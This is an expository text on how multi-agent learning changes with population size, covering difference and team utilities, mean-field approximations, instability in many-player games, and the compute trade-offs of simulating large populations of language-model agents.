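Researchers usually test a utility on tens or hundreds of agents and hope to use it with many more. A difference utility is provably aligned for any number of agents. But how fast the agents learn, and whether they settle at all, depend on quantities that can change with population size. Extending results from hundreds of agents to millions is justified only if those quantities stay the same or change in a known way.

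### A constant signal in growing noise

Suppose G is the sum of N contributions, one from each agent, and an agent's better action raises G by δ. The other agents are still exploring, so each of their contributions varies from round to round with a standard deviation of σ. If they choose independently, their variances add, and their total has a standard deviation of about σ√N, which grows with N while δ stays the same.

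To compare two actions, the agent tries each of them m times and averages the rewards. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2N/m). For δ to be twice as large as this error, the agent needs

m = 8Nσ²/δ²

trials of each action, so the number of trials grows in proportion to N. The table takes δ and σ to be 1.

| | N = 100 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the agent's own action | 1 | 1 |
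| Standard deviation of the others' total | 10 | 1,000 |
| Trials needed of each action | 800 | 8,000,000 |
| Time needed at one round a week | 31 years | 307,000 years |

Rewarding each agent with the average contribution instead of the total would not help, because averaging divides the signal and the noise by the same number.

The bar learner has a further problem because it forgets. With a learning rate of α, its estimate is only as precise as a plain average of (2 − α)/α rewards, however long it plays. At α = 0.1 that is 19 rewards. To match 800 rewards, α would have to be about 0.0025, and to match eight million it would have to be 0.00000025. An agent that learns so slowly cannot keep up with changes in the others' behaviour. A learner that a designer has tuned for 100 agents can therefore fail with a million under team utility, even with unlimited time. (The calculation is somewhat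 pessimistic, because agents that settle on an action stop adding noise. But some of them have to settle while the noise is still high.)

The difference utility subtracts the others' contributions. If contributions add up, this removes all the noise, and an agent needs the same number of trials in a population of a million as in one of a hundred. In most problems, though, agents affect one another's contributions, as they do when they attend the same night. If an agent's contribution depends about equally on k others, the remaining noise grows roughly as √k. The advantage over team utility is therefore greatest when each agent interacts with a small part of a large system.

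### When agents act alike

The square-root growth depends on the agents choosing independently. If the choices of each pair of agents have a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the total is about Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. This is the same formula used to calculate the disadvantage of similarity among language models. For large N, the standard deviation is close to σN√ρ, which grows in proportion to N.

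A correlation of 0.01, which an experimenter would probably overlook, raises the noise from 10 to 14 when there are 100 agents. When there are a million, it raises the noise from 1,000 to 100,000, and the agent needs 10,000 times as many trials as it would if the others were independent. An experimenter who tested only 100 agents would have almost no warning of this.

More trials do not help if the agent itself follows the shared influence. Suppose each agent takes action A half the time, and a common signal, such as a news report, gives every pair of agents' choices a correlation of 0.01. G rises by 1 if one particular agent takes A, but falls by 1 for each other agent that does. When this agent takes A, each of the others is one percentage point more likely to take A than when it does not. Under team utility, the agent therefore estimates the value of A as 1 − 99 × 0.01, or about zero,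 in a group of 100. In a population of a million, the estimate is about −10,000, and the agent learns to avoid A even though it is the better action.

If the agents' contributions are additive, the difference utility removes both this error and the noise, because an agent's reward no longer includes what the others did. Correlation matters most when the agents are nearly identical, like the copies of one language model that all chose the same server in Ezaki and colleagues' experiments.

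### What to hold fixed

There are several ways to make the seven-night bar bigger, and they lead to quite different problems.

| What stays the same | What a million agents face |
|---|---|
| Seven nights, comfortable crowd of c = 6 | About 143,000 agents on each night if they choose at random, and rewards of practically zero |
| Seven nights, ratio of N to c | Seven nights with comfortable crowds in the tens of thousands |
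| c = 6 and an average of 24 agents a night | Almost 42,000 nights to choose from |

In the first case, the rewards become too similar to learn from long before the population reaches a million. With 1,000 agents spread evenly across the nights, one more attendee changes the value of a night by about a billionth. The difference utility removes noise, but an agent still cannot learn which night is better when the payoff barely changes with attendance. In the third case, the learning signal stays strong, but each agent has far more options to try.

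Wolpert and colleagues varied the number of agents in the version of the bar problem where only one night counts, and compared the groups at week 2,000. Team utility worked well in small groups but got worse as the groups grew. Group size had no appreciable effect on how well the difference utility worked, and equal division did badly at every size.

In their 2001 experiments, Wolpert and Tumer ran groups of 40 to 300 agents and set c, the comfortable attendance for one night, to N/20, so it grew in proportion to the group. Seven nights at that attendance hold 35 per cent of the agents, whatever the group's size. The slope of the value curve depends only on the ratio of the attendance y to c, so one agent has the same effect on an equally crowded night in a large group as in a small one. As in 1999, performance fell more with group size under team utility than under the difference utilities.

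This way of scaling the problem is favourable but fair, because it keeps the signal constant, so any decline comes from noise or from the learner. When the agents choose at random, however, the team reward fluctuates by about the same amount at every size, because agents missing from one night turn up on another. The benefit of moving from a slightly fuller night to a slightly emptier one shrinks as 1/√N, so the number of trials needed still grows in proportion to N.

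Changing only the number of players in the minority game can be misleading. Physicists who varied both the number of players, N, and the number of patterns of winning sides that a player can remember found that fluctuations in attendance depend mainly on the ratio of patterns to players. With two strategy tables per player, attendance is steadiest when this ratio is about one third. At much higher ratios, the players do little better than if they flipped coins. At much lower ratios, many players have tables that give the same answer to the same pattern, so they choose the same side together, and the variance of attendance grows as N² instead of N.

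When players remember eight rounds, there are 256 possible patterns, and the ratio of patterns to players is 2.5 for 101 players, 0.26 for 1,001 and 0.00026 for a million. Coordination improves between 101 and 1,001 players, but a million players would herd, so an experimenter who tested only the two smaller sizes might wrongly expect the largest to do even better. Keeping a million players near the best ratio would take a memory of about 18 rounds.

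### The largest tests

The NASA papers call their collectives "massive", but the bar experiments use at most a few hundred agents. In *Designing Agent Utilities for Coordinated, Scalable and Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Tumer used up to 1,000 agents and suggested that the method would suit systems of tens or hundreds of thousands.

In Tumer's task, each agent controls a faulty sensor and decides whether to include its reading in an average. Sensor j has a fixed error a_j, and the group tries to choose sensors whose errors cancel. Three sensors with errors of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 give a perfect average together, although each of them is wrong. With n_j equal to 1 for an included sensor and 0 for the rest, the world utility is

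G = −|Σ n_j a_j| / Σ n_j

The task gets easier with size in one way, because random errors tend to cancel. Including each sensor at random with probability one half gives a typical error of 0.11 with 100 sensors and 0.036 with 1,000. A fair test of scaling must therefore compare each method with random choice at the same size, as Tumer did.

The agents were simple learners with Boltzmann choice, and each run lasted 200 rounds. Tumer compared team utility, the difference utility with the null action, and a version of the aristocrat utility that treats an agent's two actions as equally likely. The benchmark was a central search that changed some of the choices at random in each round and kept the result if it was better.

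With 1,000 agents, the error was more than 600 times as large under team utility as under the aristocrat utility, and 20 times as large under the central search. Only the aristocrat utility improved faster than random choice as the number of agents grew. The null action did better than the central search with 50 agents, did less well with 100, and did worse than the central search with 1,000.

The null-action and aristocrat utilities reward the same choice differently. Let Δ be the amount by which including a sensor raises G. The null-action version gives a reward of Δ for including the sensor and 0 for leaving it out, so an agent that leaves its sensor out learns nothing about whether that was right. The aristocrat version gives Δ/2 for including it and −Δ/2 for leaving it out. Both versions separate the two actions by Δ, but the aristocrat version spreads the noise over both estimates,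 so an agent that tries both actions equally often needs about half as many rounds to learn which is better. Tumer also puts the learnability of the null-action version at half that of the aristocrat version. This factor of two is the same at every group size, so it doesn't fully explain why the null action fell behind only in larger groups. The 200 rounds may have been too few for the slower learners.

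The choice of replacement action mattered more with 1,000 agents than with 50. Communication was not an obstacle, because the system only has to broadcast the included sensors' total error and their number. Each agent can work out its own reward from those two figures, whether there are 50 agents or a million.

Tumer also switched off some of the agents halfway through a run. Groups of 50 and 100 agents using the aristocrat utility recovered quickly. Even after losing half their members, they performed better at the end of the run than a central search that had lost none.

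In *COllective INtelligence with Task Assignment*, 't Hoen and Bohte (2003) tested up to 2,500 Q-learners. Their main game has as many tasks as agents, and G is the share of tasks that at least one agent chooses. Ten agents choosing at random would need about 2,800 attempts on average to cover all ten tasks, and a hundred agents would need about 10^42 to cover a hundred.

Agents using the team utility covered about 70 per cent of the tasks in groups of ten and 65 per cent in larger groups, which is hardly better than the 63 per cent that random choice covers in a large group. Selfish agents reached about 80 per cent and then kept competing for the same tasks. Agents using the difference utility spread out successfully, but took longer in larger groups.

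't Hoen and Bohte traced part of the delay to penalising every agent on a shared task equally. If five agents choose the same task, only four need to move, but an equal penalty pushes all five away. They therefore rewarded one of the five and penalised the rest. With 2,500 agents, picking the winner at random made learning much faster, and picking the agent with the highest estimate for the task worked even better. This reward is no longer exactly aligned, because a winner that moves from a shared task to an empty one raises G but gains nothing itself. Like Arthur's customers, the agents in this large group needed to differ from one another, and here the benefit of that difference outweighed the loss of exact alignment.

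The researchers also built a harder bar problem, in which each of seven bars is worth visiting only if at least a seventh of all the agents come. With 49 agents, every version of the difference utility worked well. With 343 agents, the plain version was still stuck after 150,000 rounds. The two versions with a winner succeeded only after the researchers slightly increased the reward or raised the learning rate to 10, far outside its usual range of 0 to 1. They concluded that they were reaching the limit of a straightforward application of the method.

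The threshold helps explain this. In the larger game, an agent's arrival makes a bar worthwhile only if exactly 48 others are there. When everyone chooses at random, that happens about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the game with 49 agents. So an agent's choice can make a difference less often as the group grows, even after the subtraction removes everything that happened at the other bars.

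't Hoen and Bohte could not go beyond 2,500 agents in the task game because of limited computer memory. Each agent needed one estimate per task, so 2,500 agents already required more than six million estimates, and a million agents with a million tasks would require 10^12. The evidence for difference utilities therefore stops at a population 400 times smaller than a million, and in the harder bar problem, difficulties appeared at 343 agents.

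### The mean-field limit

Theorists often study very large populations by starting with infinitely many agents. Physicists use the term *mean field* for the average influence of many particles on one of them. Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang and colleagues, applied the idea to games.

Suppose that a large number of commuters each choose between a train that takes 40 minutes and a road that takes 20 + 40x minutes when a fraction x of them drive. The mean-field method has three steps:

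1. Replace the others by their average. Each commuter treats x as a fixed number, say 0.8.
2. Solve the problem for one agent. At x = 0.8 the road takes 52 minutes, so the commuter takes the train.
3. Check consistency. If every commuter does this, nobody drives, which contradicts x = 0.8, so the guess was wrong.

Only x = 0.5 passes the check. When commuters split evenly between the road and the train, both take 40 minutes, so no commuter has a reason to switch.

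The first step is harmless if one commuter hardly affects x. One extra driver adds 4 minutes to the drive among ten commuters, but only 0.00004 minutes among a million. The error due to chance also shrinks as the number of commuters N grows, in proportion to 1/√N. If each commuter tosses a coin, the time on the road typically differs from the predicted 40 minutes by about 2 minutes with 100 commuters and by about one second with a million.

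In the large-population limit, when each commuter minimises their own travel time, the average is 40 minutes and the road saves nobody any time. Under team utility, each commuter would instead receive the population's average travel time. One commuter's effect on that average vanishes as N grows, so in the limit every choice is equally good and any value of x is an equilibrium.

The difference utility still guides drivers' choices. It adds a driver's own time to the total delay that driver causes the others, which is 40x minutes. Driving therefore counts as 20 + 80x minutes, which equals the train's 40 minutes at x = 0.25. The average travel time is then 37.5 minutes, the lowest possible. The ranking of the utilities is therefore the same in an infinite population, except that team utility no longer guides drivers' choices.

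Hu, Leung and Leung (2019) derived a mean-field model of simple Q-learners in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*. The replicator-like equation for Q-learning tracks each agent's action probabilities separately, so a million agents need a million linked sets of equations. The mean-field model instead tracks how reward estimates are distributed across the population, using a system of three equations regardless of the number of agents.

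The reasoning has the same three steps. Boltzmann choice gives the behaviour of an agent with any particular set of estimates Q. Averaging over the population gives the share of agents taking each action, and those shares determine the average reward r_a for action a. Each agent's estimate for a then moves towards r_a, at a rate that depends on how often the agent takes that action. If p is the density of agents with estimates Q, x_a is their probability of taking action a, and the luck in individual rewards averages out, this becomes

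∂p/∂t = −Σ_a ∂/∂Q_a [ p · α x_a (r_a − Q_a) ]

The equation tracks the share of agents holding each set of estimates, and agents leave one set only by moving to another. Unlike an equation for a single typical agent, it can describe populations whose members start with different estimates.

*Mean-field reinforcement learning* extends the method to agents that move between states, such as drivers who go from one district to another. An equilibrium is then a policy and a distribution of agents over the states such that the policy is optimal for one agent given the distribution, and the distribution results when everyone follows the policy. The method requires that all agents face the same rules and that only the number of agents in each state matters, not who they are.

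### When a million is not close to infinity

In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) ask how many agents a real game must have before the mean-field solution is a good guide. They give all N players the mean-field policy and measure its *exploitability*, the most one player could gain by switching policies. Their theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and that rewards and movements between states depend smoothly on the population.

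For a game that lasts H steps, they prove that exploitability is at most a constant times

H²(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N)

L measures how much a small deviation in the population's distribution can grow in one step. If L is 0.5, deviations die out, the fraction (1 − L^H)/(1 − L) stays below 2, and the bound grows roughly as H². If L is 2, the fraction equals 2^H − 1, which exceeds a million after 20 steps. Keeping the same guarantee then requires at least four times as many agents for each additional step.

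An upper bound can overstate the error, so Yardim and colleagues also constructed a game in which the approximation fails. It has six states and two actions. In the mean-field solution, half the population is on the left and half on the right at every second step. In a finite population of N agents, chance makes one side slightly larger, by an amount of order 1/√N. The rules of the game multiply this imbalance by about five every two steps, so all the agents are soon on the same side.

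Leaving constants aside, the imbalance takes about three steps to become large with 100 agents and about nine with a million, so multiplying the population by 10,000 delays this by about six steps. Yardim and colleagues prove that in this game exploitability grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of the order of 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps and a billion for 30.

Similar results hold for games without an end, where future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. If the population's movements do not magnify deviations, exploitability is at most a constant times (1 − γ)⁻³/√N. At γ = 0.95 and N = 1,000,000, this bound is 8 times the constant, in a game where total reward cannot exceed 20. Without the condition on movements, exploitability in some games shrinks only as N to the power −log₂(1/γ). At γ = 0.95, going from 100 agents to a million cuts it by about half,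 whereas 1/√N would cut it by a factor of 100.

The examples are worst cases, in which deviations grow because the agents' movements both depend on the population and change it. If the movements do not depend on the population, deviations cannot grow in this way. Games without states are safer still, and Yardim and colleagues cite an error of order 1/√N for them. The bar with c = N/20 is such a game if each week is taken separately.

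Learning reintroduces feedback, because agents' reward estimates depend on past rewards. Suppose that agents in the bar problem, with an aligned utility and a low temperature, start out spread exactly evenly across the nights. The mean-field equation keeps them there, because no night is better than another. In any finite population, however large, chance upsets this unstable balance and the agents move towards a much better arrangement with one packed night, so the mean-field equation predicts the wrong outcome.

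Later work relaxes the requirement that all agents be alike. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) treats several populations. The error of the mean-field approximation depends on the size of each population and on how sensitive the game is to it. If there are finitely many states and actions, the error has the usual square-root dependence on population size. Having a million passengers would therefore not offset the error from having only a hundred drivers if the outcome depends heavily on the drivers.

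*Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies shocks that hit all agents together, which do not average out however many agents there are. The population average is then random, and each agent has to respond as it changes. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the paper bounds the difference between an agent's state in the N-player game and in the infinite-population limit. A mean-field model can therefore still be used when agents are correlated, provided that the modeller includes the source of the correlation.

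Even where the limit is accurate, its equilibrium can be hard to compute. Yardim and colleagues prove that the of problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general N-player game, for which there is no known efficient method. Learning algorithms with guarantees rely on extra conditions. Some guarantees apply when the agents' movements do not depend on the population and the rewards satisfy a condition called monotonicity. Others apply when the population settles down under every policy and the designer adds a strong incentive to choose at random. This incentive makes learning stable but moves the result away from the true equilibrium.

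### Learning that never settles

Other researchers keep the number of agents finite and study whether learning converges as more players join. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games with p players, in which each player has a random but fixed payoff for every combination of actions. Galla and Farmer had earlier found that with two players, learning can converge, cycle or become chaotic, depending on how long the players remember and how opposed their interests are.

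The players use Boltzmann choice and gradually forget old payoffs. The ratio of their forgetting rate to the strength of their response to payoffs acts as a temperature. If the payoffs of different players are unrelated, learning converges to a single stable point only when this temperature exceeds

√(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. That is 1.6 for two players, 16 for 101 and about 1,650 for a million. On the same scale, the average payoffs of a player's actions typically differ by about 1 when the opponents choose at random. At a temperature of 16, an action that is better by 1 is only 6 per cent more likely than its alternative. At 1,650 it is 0.06 per cent more likely. A very large group of this kind settles only if its members almost ignore their rewards.

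Below that temperature, Sanders and colleagues mostly found chaos when players' payoffs tended to be opposed, with some actions common for long periods and then almost absent. When payoffs tend to agree, as under team utility, learning settles, but at one of many possible points. For a large group with a shared goal, settling at a poor point is therefore a bigger risk than never settling.

The formula assumes that each player has a very large number of actions and learns slowly. It also assumes that players respond to the others' exact probabilities instead of sampled actions, which removes one source of noise. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five players, with as few as four actions each in the largest games. A game with ten players and ten actions each would need 100 billion random payoffs. The simulations followed the theory well for two players and more loosely for five.

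Exploration can restore stability. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, proved that the smooth Q-learning equation converges to a unique equilibrium in any game if the agents explore enough. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, then showed that the amount can depend on how many others an agent interacts with instead of on the whole population. One sufficient condition is that every agent's temperature satisfies

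T > δ × (number of neighbours)

where δ now stands for the most that one neighbour can change the agent's reward for an action. If δ is 1, a million agents in a ring need a temperature above 2, just as ten agents do. If all of them interact with one another, the condition requires a temperature of almost a million. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern in its calculations, with the required exploration growing linearly in a fully connected network and not at all in a ring.

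These results apply to the averaged equation for agents without states. The network theorem covers games whose payoffs add up over pairs of neighbours, although the condition above applies more generally. The equilibrium is the resting point of Boltzmann choice, which only approximates a Nash equilibrium when agents explore. Hussain and colleagues therefore propose a central procedure that sets exploration rates low enough to bring the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium but high enough to keep learning stable.

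Having many players makes learning unstable in random games but predictable in the mean-field limit. These results are compatible because the two theories make different assumptions about how much one player can affect the others. In a random game, one player's switch can completely change everyone else's payoffs, however many players there are, whereas in a mean-field game each player's influence shrinks as 1/N.

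The exploration condition covers both cases. Under equal division in the bar with c = N/20, an agent's share is exp(−y/c), and one extra attendee lowers it by at most about 20/N. Multiplying this by the N − 1 other agents gives a required temperature of at most about 20, however large the population. This guarantee is weak, because no share is larger than 1 and agents at a temperature of 20 would therefore choose almost at random. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and equal division leads to a stable, even spread at far lower temperatures.

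## Detailed agents or many agents

Researchers can run a large population on a computer only if each decision is cheap enough. The total cost of an experiment is roughly

agents × rounds × repeated runs × cost of one decision

Suppose a million bar learners play for 500 rounds, the experimenter repeats the simulation 20 times, and each decision takes about 100 arithmetic operations. The experiment then takes roughly 10^6 × 500 × 20 × 100 = 10^12 operations. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 1,000-token call to a model with 10 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^13 operations. One decision by one language-model agent therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as the entire experiment with simple learners.

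If all million agents called the model in every round, the experiment would need 10^10 calls, or 2 × 10^23 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would finish the simple version in a thousandth of a second and the language-model version in about six years. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since real chips rarely reach their top speed and a program can reuse work on text that many prompts share.

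An experimenter limited to 10,000 calls could do 20 runs with ten agents and 50 rounds each, or one run with 1,000 agents and ten rounds. The single large run would not show how much the results vary between runs, and ten rounds may be far too few. In the 1999 bar experiment, groups with the team utility took 6,500 weeks to converge.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in large social simulations between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. Researchers have found several ways to run more agents on the same budget, and each sacrifices something different.

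### Surrogate agents

A *surrogate agent* is a statistical copy of another agent that takes less computation to run than the original. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) made such copies for a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers at most its last five encounters.

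Each encounter has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents can pick either word. An agent can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. For every state, Flint and colleagues gave a language model the matching prompt and recorded in a table the probability it assigned to each word. The simulated agents then drew their words according to these probabilities. A thousand runs with 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds each would involve 20 billion decisions, but the table for one model and one pair of words has 1,365 entries.

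The researchers checked the copies in two ways. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and the words "his" and "her", they collected 1,000 answers from the model itself in each of 64 memory states. The answers differed significantly from the table in four states, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5 per cent level they used. In three cases they also ran real language models in groups of several sizes, and the copies gave closely matching results. This second comparison is less precise because each result rests on 50 direct runs, or 20 for Llama 3.1, so the standard error can be as large as 7 percentage points, or 11 for Llama 3.1.

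Running the largest populations directly would have cost too much, but the surrogates can reasonably be trusted at that scale. The prompt describes only the agent's own memory, so an agent with a given memory gets the same prompt in a group of 10,000 as in a pair. The main remaining risk is that small errors in the table add up over many encounters.

Both words earn the same reward, so rewards alone cannot determine which one a group adopts. In small groups, early chance events often determine the choice. As groups grow, the model's tendencies matter more, until every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and 100 per cent over four increasing group sizes. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model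 and the words.

Larger groups could reverse an individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so testing only smaller groups would have led to the wrong prediction. The chosen word also depended on the model. Groups of Phi-4 and Qwen agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the individual agents' initial preferences were nearly identical.

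The method works because the game has few states. With ten words instead of two, each encounter would have 100 possible outcomes, and an agent with a memory of five could be in about 10^10 states. The method also requires the model to answer before it gives its reasons. If it reasoned first, its choice would depend on text it had not yet written, and the experimenter would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. A thousand answers for each of the 1,365 states would take about 1.4 million calls.

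### Strategies written in advance

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a complete strategy before the game began. Each model described its strategy in words and then translated it into a program, which played all the rounds. Three models produced 9,216 strategies for three games, using roughly 18,000 calls. If the models had made every decision, a single 20-round game with 256 players would have taken 5,120 calls, and Willis and colleagues played 200 games for each mixture of strategies they tested.

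Half of the prompts specified a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half specified a selfish one. This is close to comparing team utility with an agent's own payoff, though an adjective is more open to interpretation than a formula.

In one of the games, every player receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and players who do not contribute also keep 1. With 256 players, the total payoff is highest, at 640, when exactly 128 contribute, and falls to 512 if everyone does. Players using the collective strategies contributed too often, so groups did best when only about half of their members used one. Under team utility, a player would gain by withdrawing a surplus contribution, but the players cannot communicate, so they have no easy way to settle who should withdraw.

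In another experiment, 512 simulated users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. The table shows the group's total payoff at the end, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions double and everyone shares them | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk: at least half must contribute | 57 | 23 |
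| Common resource: the stock regrows if players hold back | 91 | 15 |

Selfish strategies dominated in the larger groups, but contributors also got less back in those groups. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 2/n in a group of n, which is 0.5 among four players and 0.03 among 64. The net loss from contributing therefore nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. An experimenter could isolate the effect of group size by multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2 in groups of 64, which would keep the contributor's return at 0.5.

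A program can respond to the other players, but only by rules the model wrote beforehand. The main analyses do not compare the programs with the same models playing round by round. The two could behave differently, because a language model's actions don't always follow from its stated reasoning, as Huynh and colleagues found in the catastrophe game. But if people deploy their assistants as fixed programs, the comparison matters less, because the programs are then the agents of interest.

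### Shared archetypes

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, simulated 8.4 million inhabitants of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their prompt describes a person by age, gender, income and area, adds information such as recent case numbers, and asks whether this person would stay at home or go to work. People with the same characteristics form an *archetype*. The language model answers several times for each archetype, and the share of "yes" answers becomes each member's probability of saying yes. If two of three answers to the question about work are "yes", each member goes to work with a probability of two thirds. About 400 queries covered one weekly decision for the whole city.

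The prompt describes a person only by age, gender, income and area, so separate calls for two members of the same archetype would use identical text. Grouping them therefore loses little compared with making 8.4 million separate calls. More is lost by leaving out of the prompt whatever else distinguishes those two people.

Three answers also give only a rough estimate of a probability. If the true value is one half, the standard error is 29 percentage points. With at most 400 archetypes, the average archetype has at least 21,000 members, who all share its error. Adding more members does not reduce that error.

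Archetypes are a poor fit for problems in which similar agents must learn to do different things. In 't Hoen and Bohte's task game, all the agents would belong to one archetype. If they all drew their tasks from the same probabilities, a large group would cover at most 63 per cent of the tasks on average, the same as by choosing at random.

Chopra and colleagues compared archetypes with two alternatives. One used hand-written rules for the full population. The other made a separate call for each agent. The researchers allowed 300 calls per step, so this version was limited to 300 agents, and they scaled its results up to the whole city. The table gives the mean squared errors of the forecasts.

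| Type of agent | Number of agents | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Individual language-model agents | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Simple rules for the whole city thus produced better forecasts than detailed behaviour for 300 people. Epidemics are especially hard to simulate with a small sample, because one infected agent among 300 represents 28,000 people. The result is weaker evidence about problems where the real group is small, such as seven cars sharing a few charging points. The language model may also have learned about the course of the pandemic from its training data, a problem that Chopra and colleagues acknowledge.

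### A million language-model agents

Some researchers run very large numbers of language-model agents more directly. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) describes AgentSociety, a system that simulates 10,000 agents in a virtual city, and GenSim, which supports up to 100,000. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope*, ran a million agents on four machines. The agents played a game in which each names a number and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. This game suits large simulations because the agents choose independently within a round, so the machines can process many at once.

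The number of agents can be a misleading measure of how much behaviour a simulation contains. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social network with a million ordinary users and 196 well-connected ones. Each ordinary user had a 1 per cent chance of becoming active at each of 60 steps. That gives about 600,000 activations, or 0.6 per user, and roughly 55 per cent of ordinary users would never become active. The simulation still occupied 24 graphics processors for up to a week, so repeating it 20 times on the same machines could take 20 weeks.

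Low activity is realistic on a social network, where many users rarely post. But it would make an experiment like the seven-night bar useless, because an agent that goes out once or not at all cannot learn which night is best.

Yang and colleagues also found an effect that appeared only in larger groups. They showed agents false posts, some of which started with a dislike. Among 100 agents, the dislike made no visible difference to the comments. Among 10,000, comments on the disliked posts expressed significantly more disagreement than comments on the others. Either the dislike did not influence the smaller group, or that group produced too few comments to reveal the effect.

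In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) reached a billion agents by training a small neural network to imitate a language model. In their main simulation, well-connected agents try to change their neighbours' opinions on statements such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The method resembles archetypes in that the agents draw on 10,000 personal profiles, each representing about 100,000 agents.

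Five runs with a billion agents had a spread of less than 0.01 per cent of the average, but this precision is little evidence of accuracy. Guan and colleagues trained five types of surrogate on the unemployment statement, which predicted individual reactions about equally well. Yet their estimates of how often an interaction changes someone's opinion differed from the language model's by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points. The type used for the billion-agent simulation had the smallest error. On another topic, switching the agents' language from Chinese to French changed the same rate by 4.7 points. Adding agents cannot average out these errors, because every agent has them.

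Guan and colleagues also had agents play a trust game in which one player decides how much money to send to a stranger. They report that the gap between younger and older senders was wider in larger populations. But in a one-off game between two strangers, population size cannot affect the sender's choice. Adding more pairs makes the estimate of the gap more precise without changing the expected gap. Population size can change behaviour only when agents respond to one another, as they do in the naming game.

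### Start simple or start with detail

Long before language models existed, researchers disagreed about how much detail agents need. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997) that the assumptions of an agent-based model should be simple even if its subject is complicated. His best argument is that when a simulation produces a surprising result, the researcher needs to find out which assumption caused it, and that is much easier when there are few assumptions.

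The compute estimates support him. Ten assumptions that a researcher can switch on or off give 1,024 versions of a model. Running the million simple learners in every version would take about 10^15 operations, as many as around 50 calls to the language model in the earlier example.

Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss took the opposite view in *From KISS to KIDS* (2005). KISS stands for "keep it simple, stupid" and KIDS for "keep it descriptive, stupid". They argued that researchers should start with a model that reflects the available evidence and simplify it only where this proves justified. The world may not be simple, and someone who starts with a simple model can't know whether the omitted details matter.

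The two-price market illustrates their point, because punishment works there only if sellers both remember recent prices and care about future profits. A researcher who started with sellers that did neither, and added each feature on its own, would see no effect and might discard both. Starting with both features and removing each in turn would show that both are necessary.

Language-model agents do not fit neatly into either approach. They are detailed, but most of the detail comes from their training rather than from evidence about the people they represent, and a researcher cannot remove it one assumption at a time. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that researchers can partly remedy this by changing a prompt, replaying the interaction and comparing the results.

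If the subject is a population of language-model agents, however, the language model describes the agents accurately and the bar learner simplifies them. Edmonds and Moss's order then makes good sense, and Flint and colleagues followed it when they started with a language model, replaced it with a table and tested the replacement. Axelrod's approach is better for comparing utilities, because the researcher needs to be sure that the utility caused the difference.

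### Checks for claims about large populations

A result from one kind of agent may be peculiar to that agent, so researchers should test several kinds. Flint and colleagues tested four language models and found that some groups settled on opposite words. Yang and colleagues used mainly one model in their simulations, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so their herd effect may not occur with others.

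Comparing utilities also requires separate tuning for each one. Wolpert and Tumer did this in 2001, but the original rover experiment did not. For language models, the wording of the prompt plays a similar role. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude, which reduces the influence of any one word, but they did not look for the wording that made each attitude perform best.

Testing several group sizes shows whether a trend continues, levels off or reverses. Flint and colleagues tested sizes from a single agent to many thousands. Chopra and colleagues tested individual language-model agents only in a group of 300, so their comparison does not show how quickly the forecasts would improve with more agents. Researchers also need to state what they kept constant as the group grew.

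When an agent that needs less computation replaces the original, it should reproduce both individual choices and group behaviour. Guan and colleagues found that matching individual choices does not guarantee matching group behaviour. One version of their neural network scored 0.843 for predicting individual reactions but misjudged the overall rate of opinion change by 7.1 percentage points. A later version scored slightly lower, 0.835, but was off by only 2.5 points. They also ran 10,000 agents with the network making none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the decisions, and opinions followed similar paths each time. Willis and colleagues' main analyses do not include an equivalent test of their programs.

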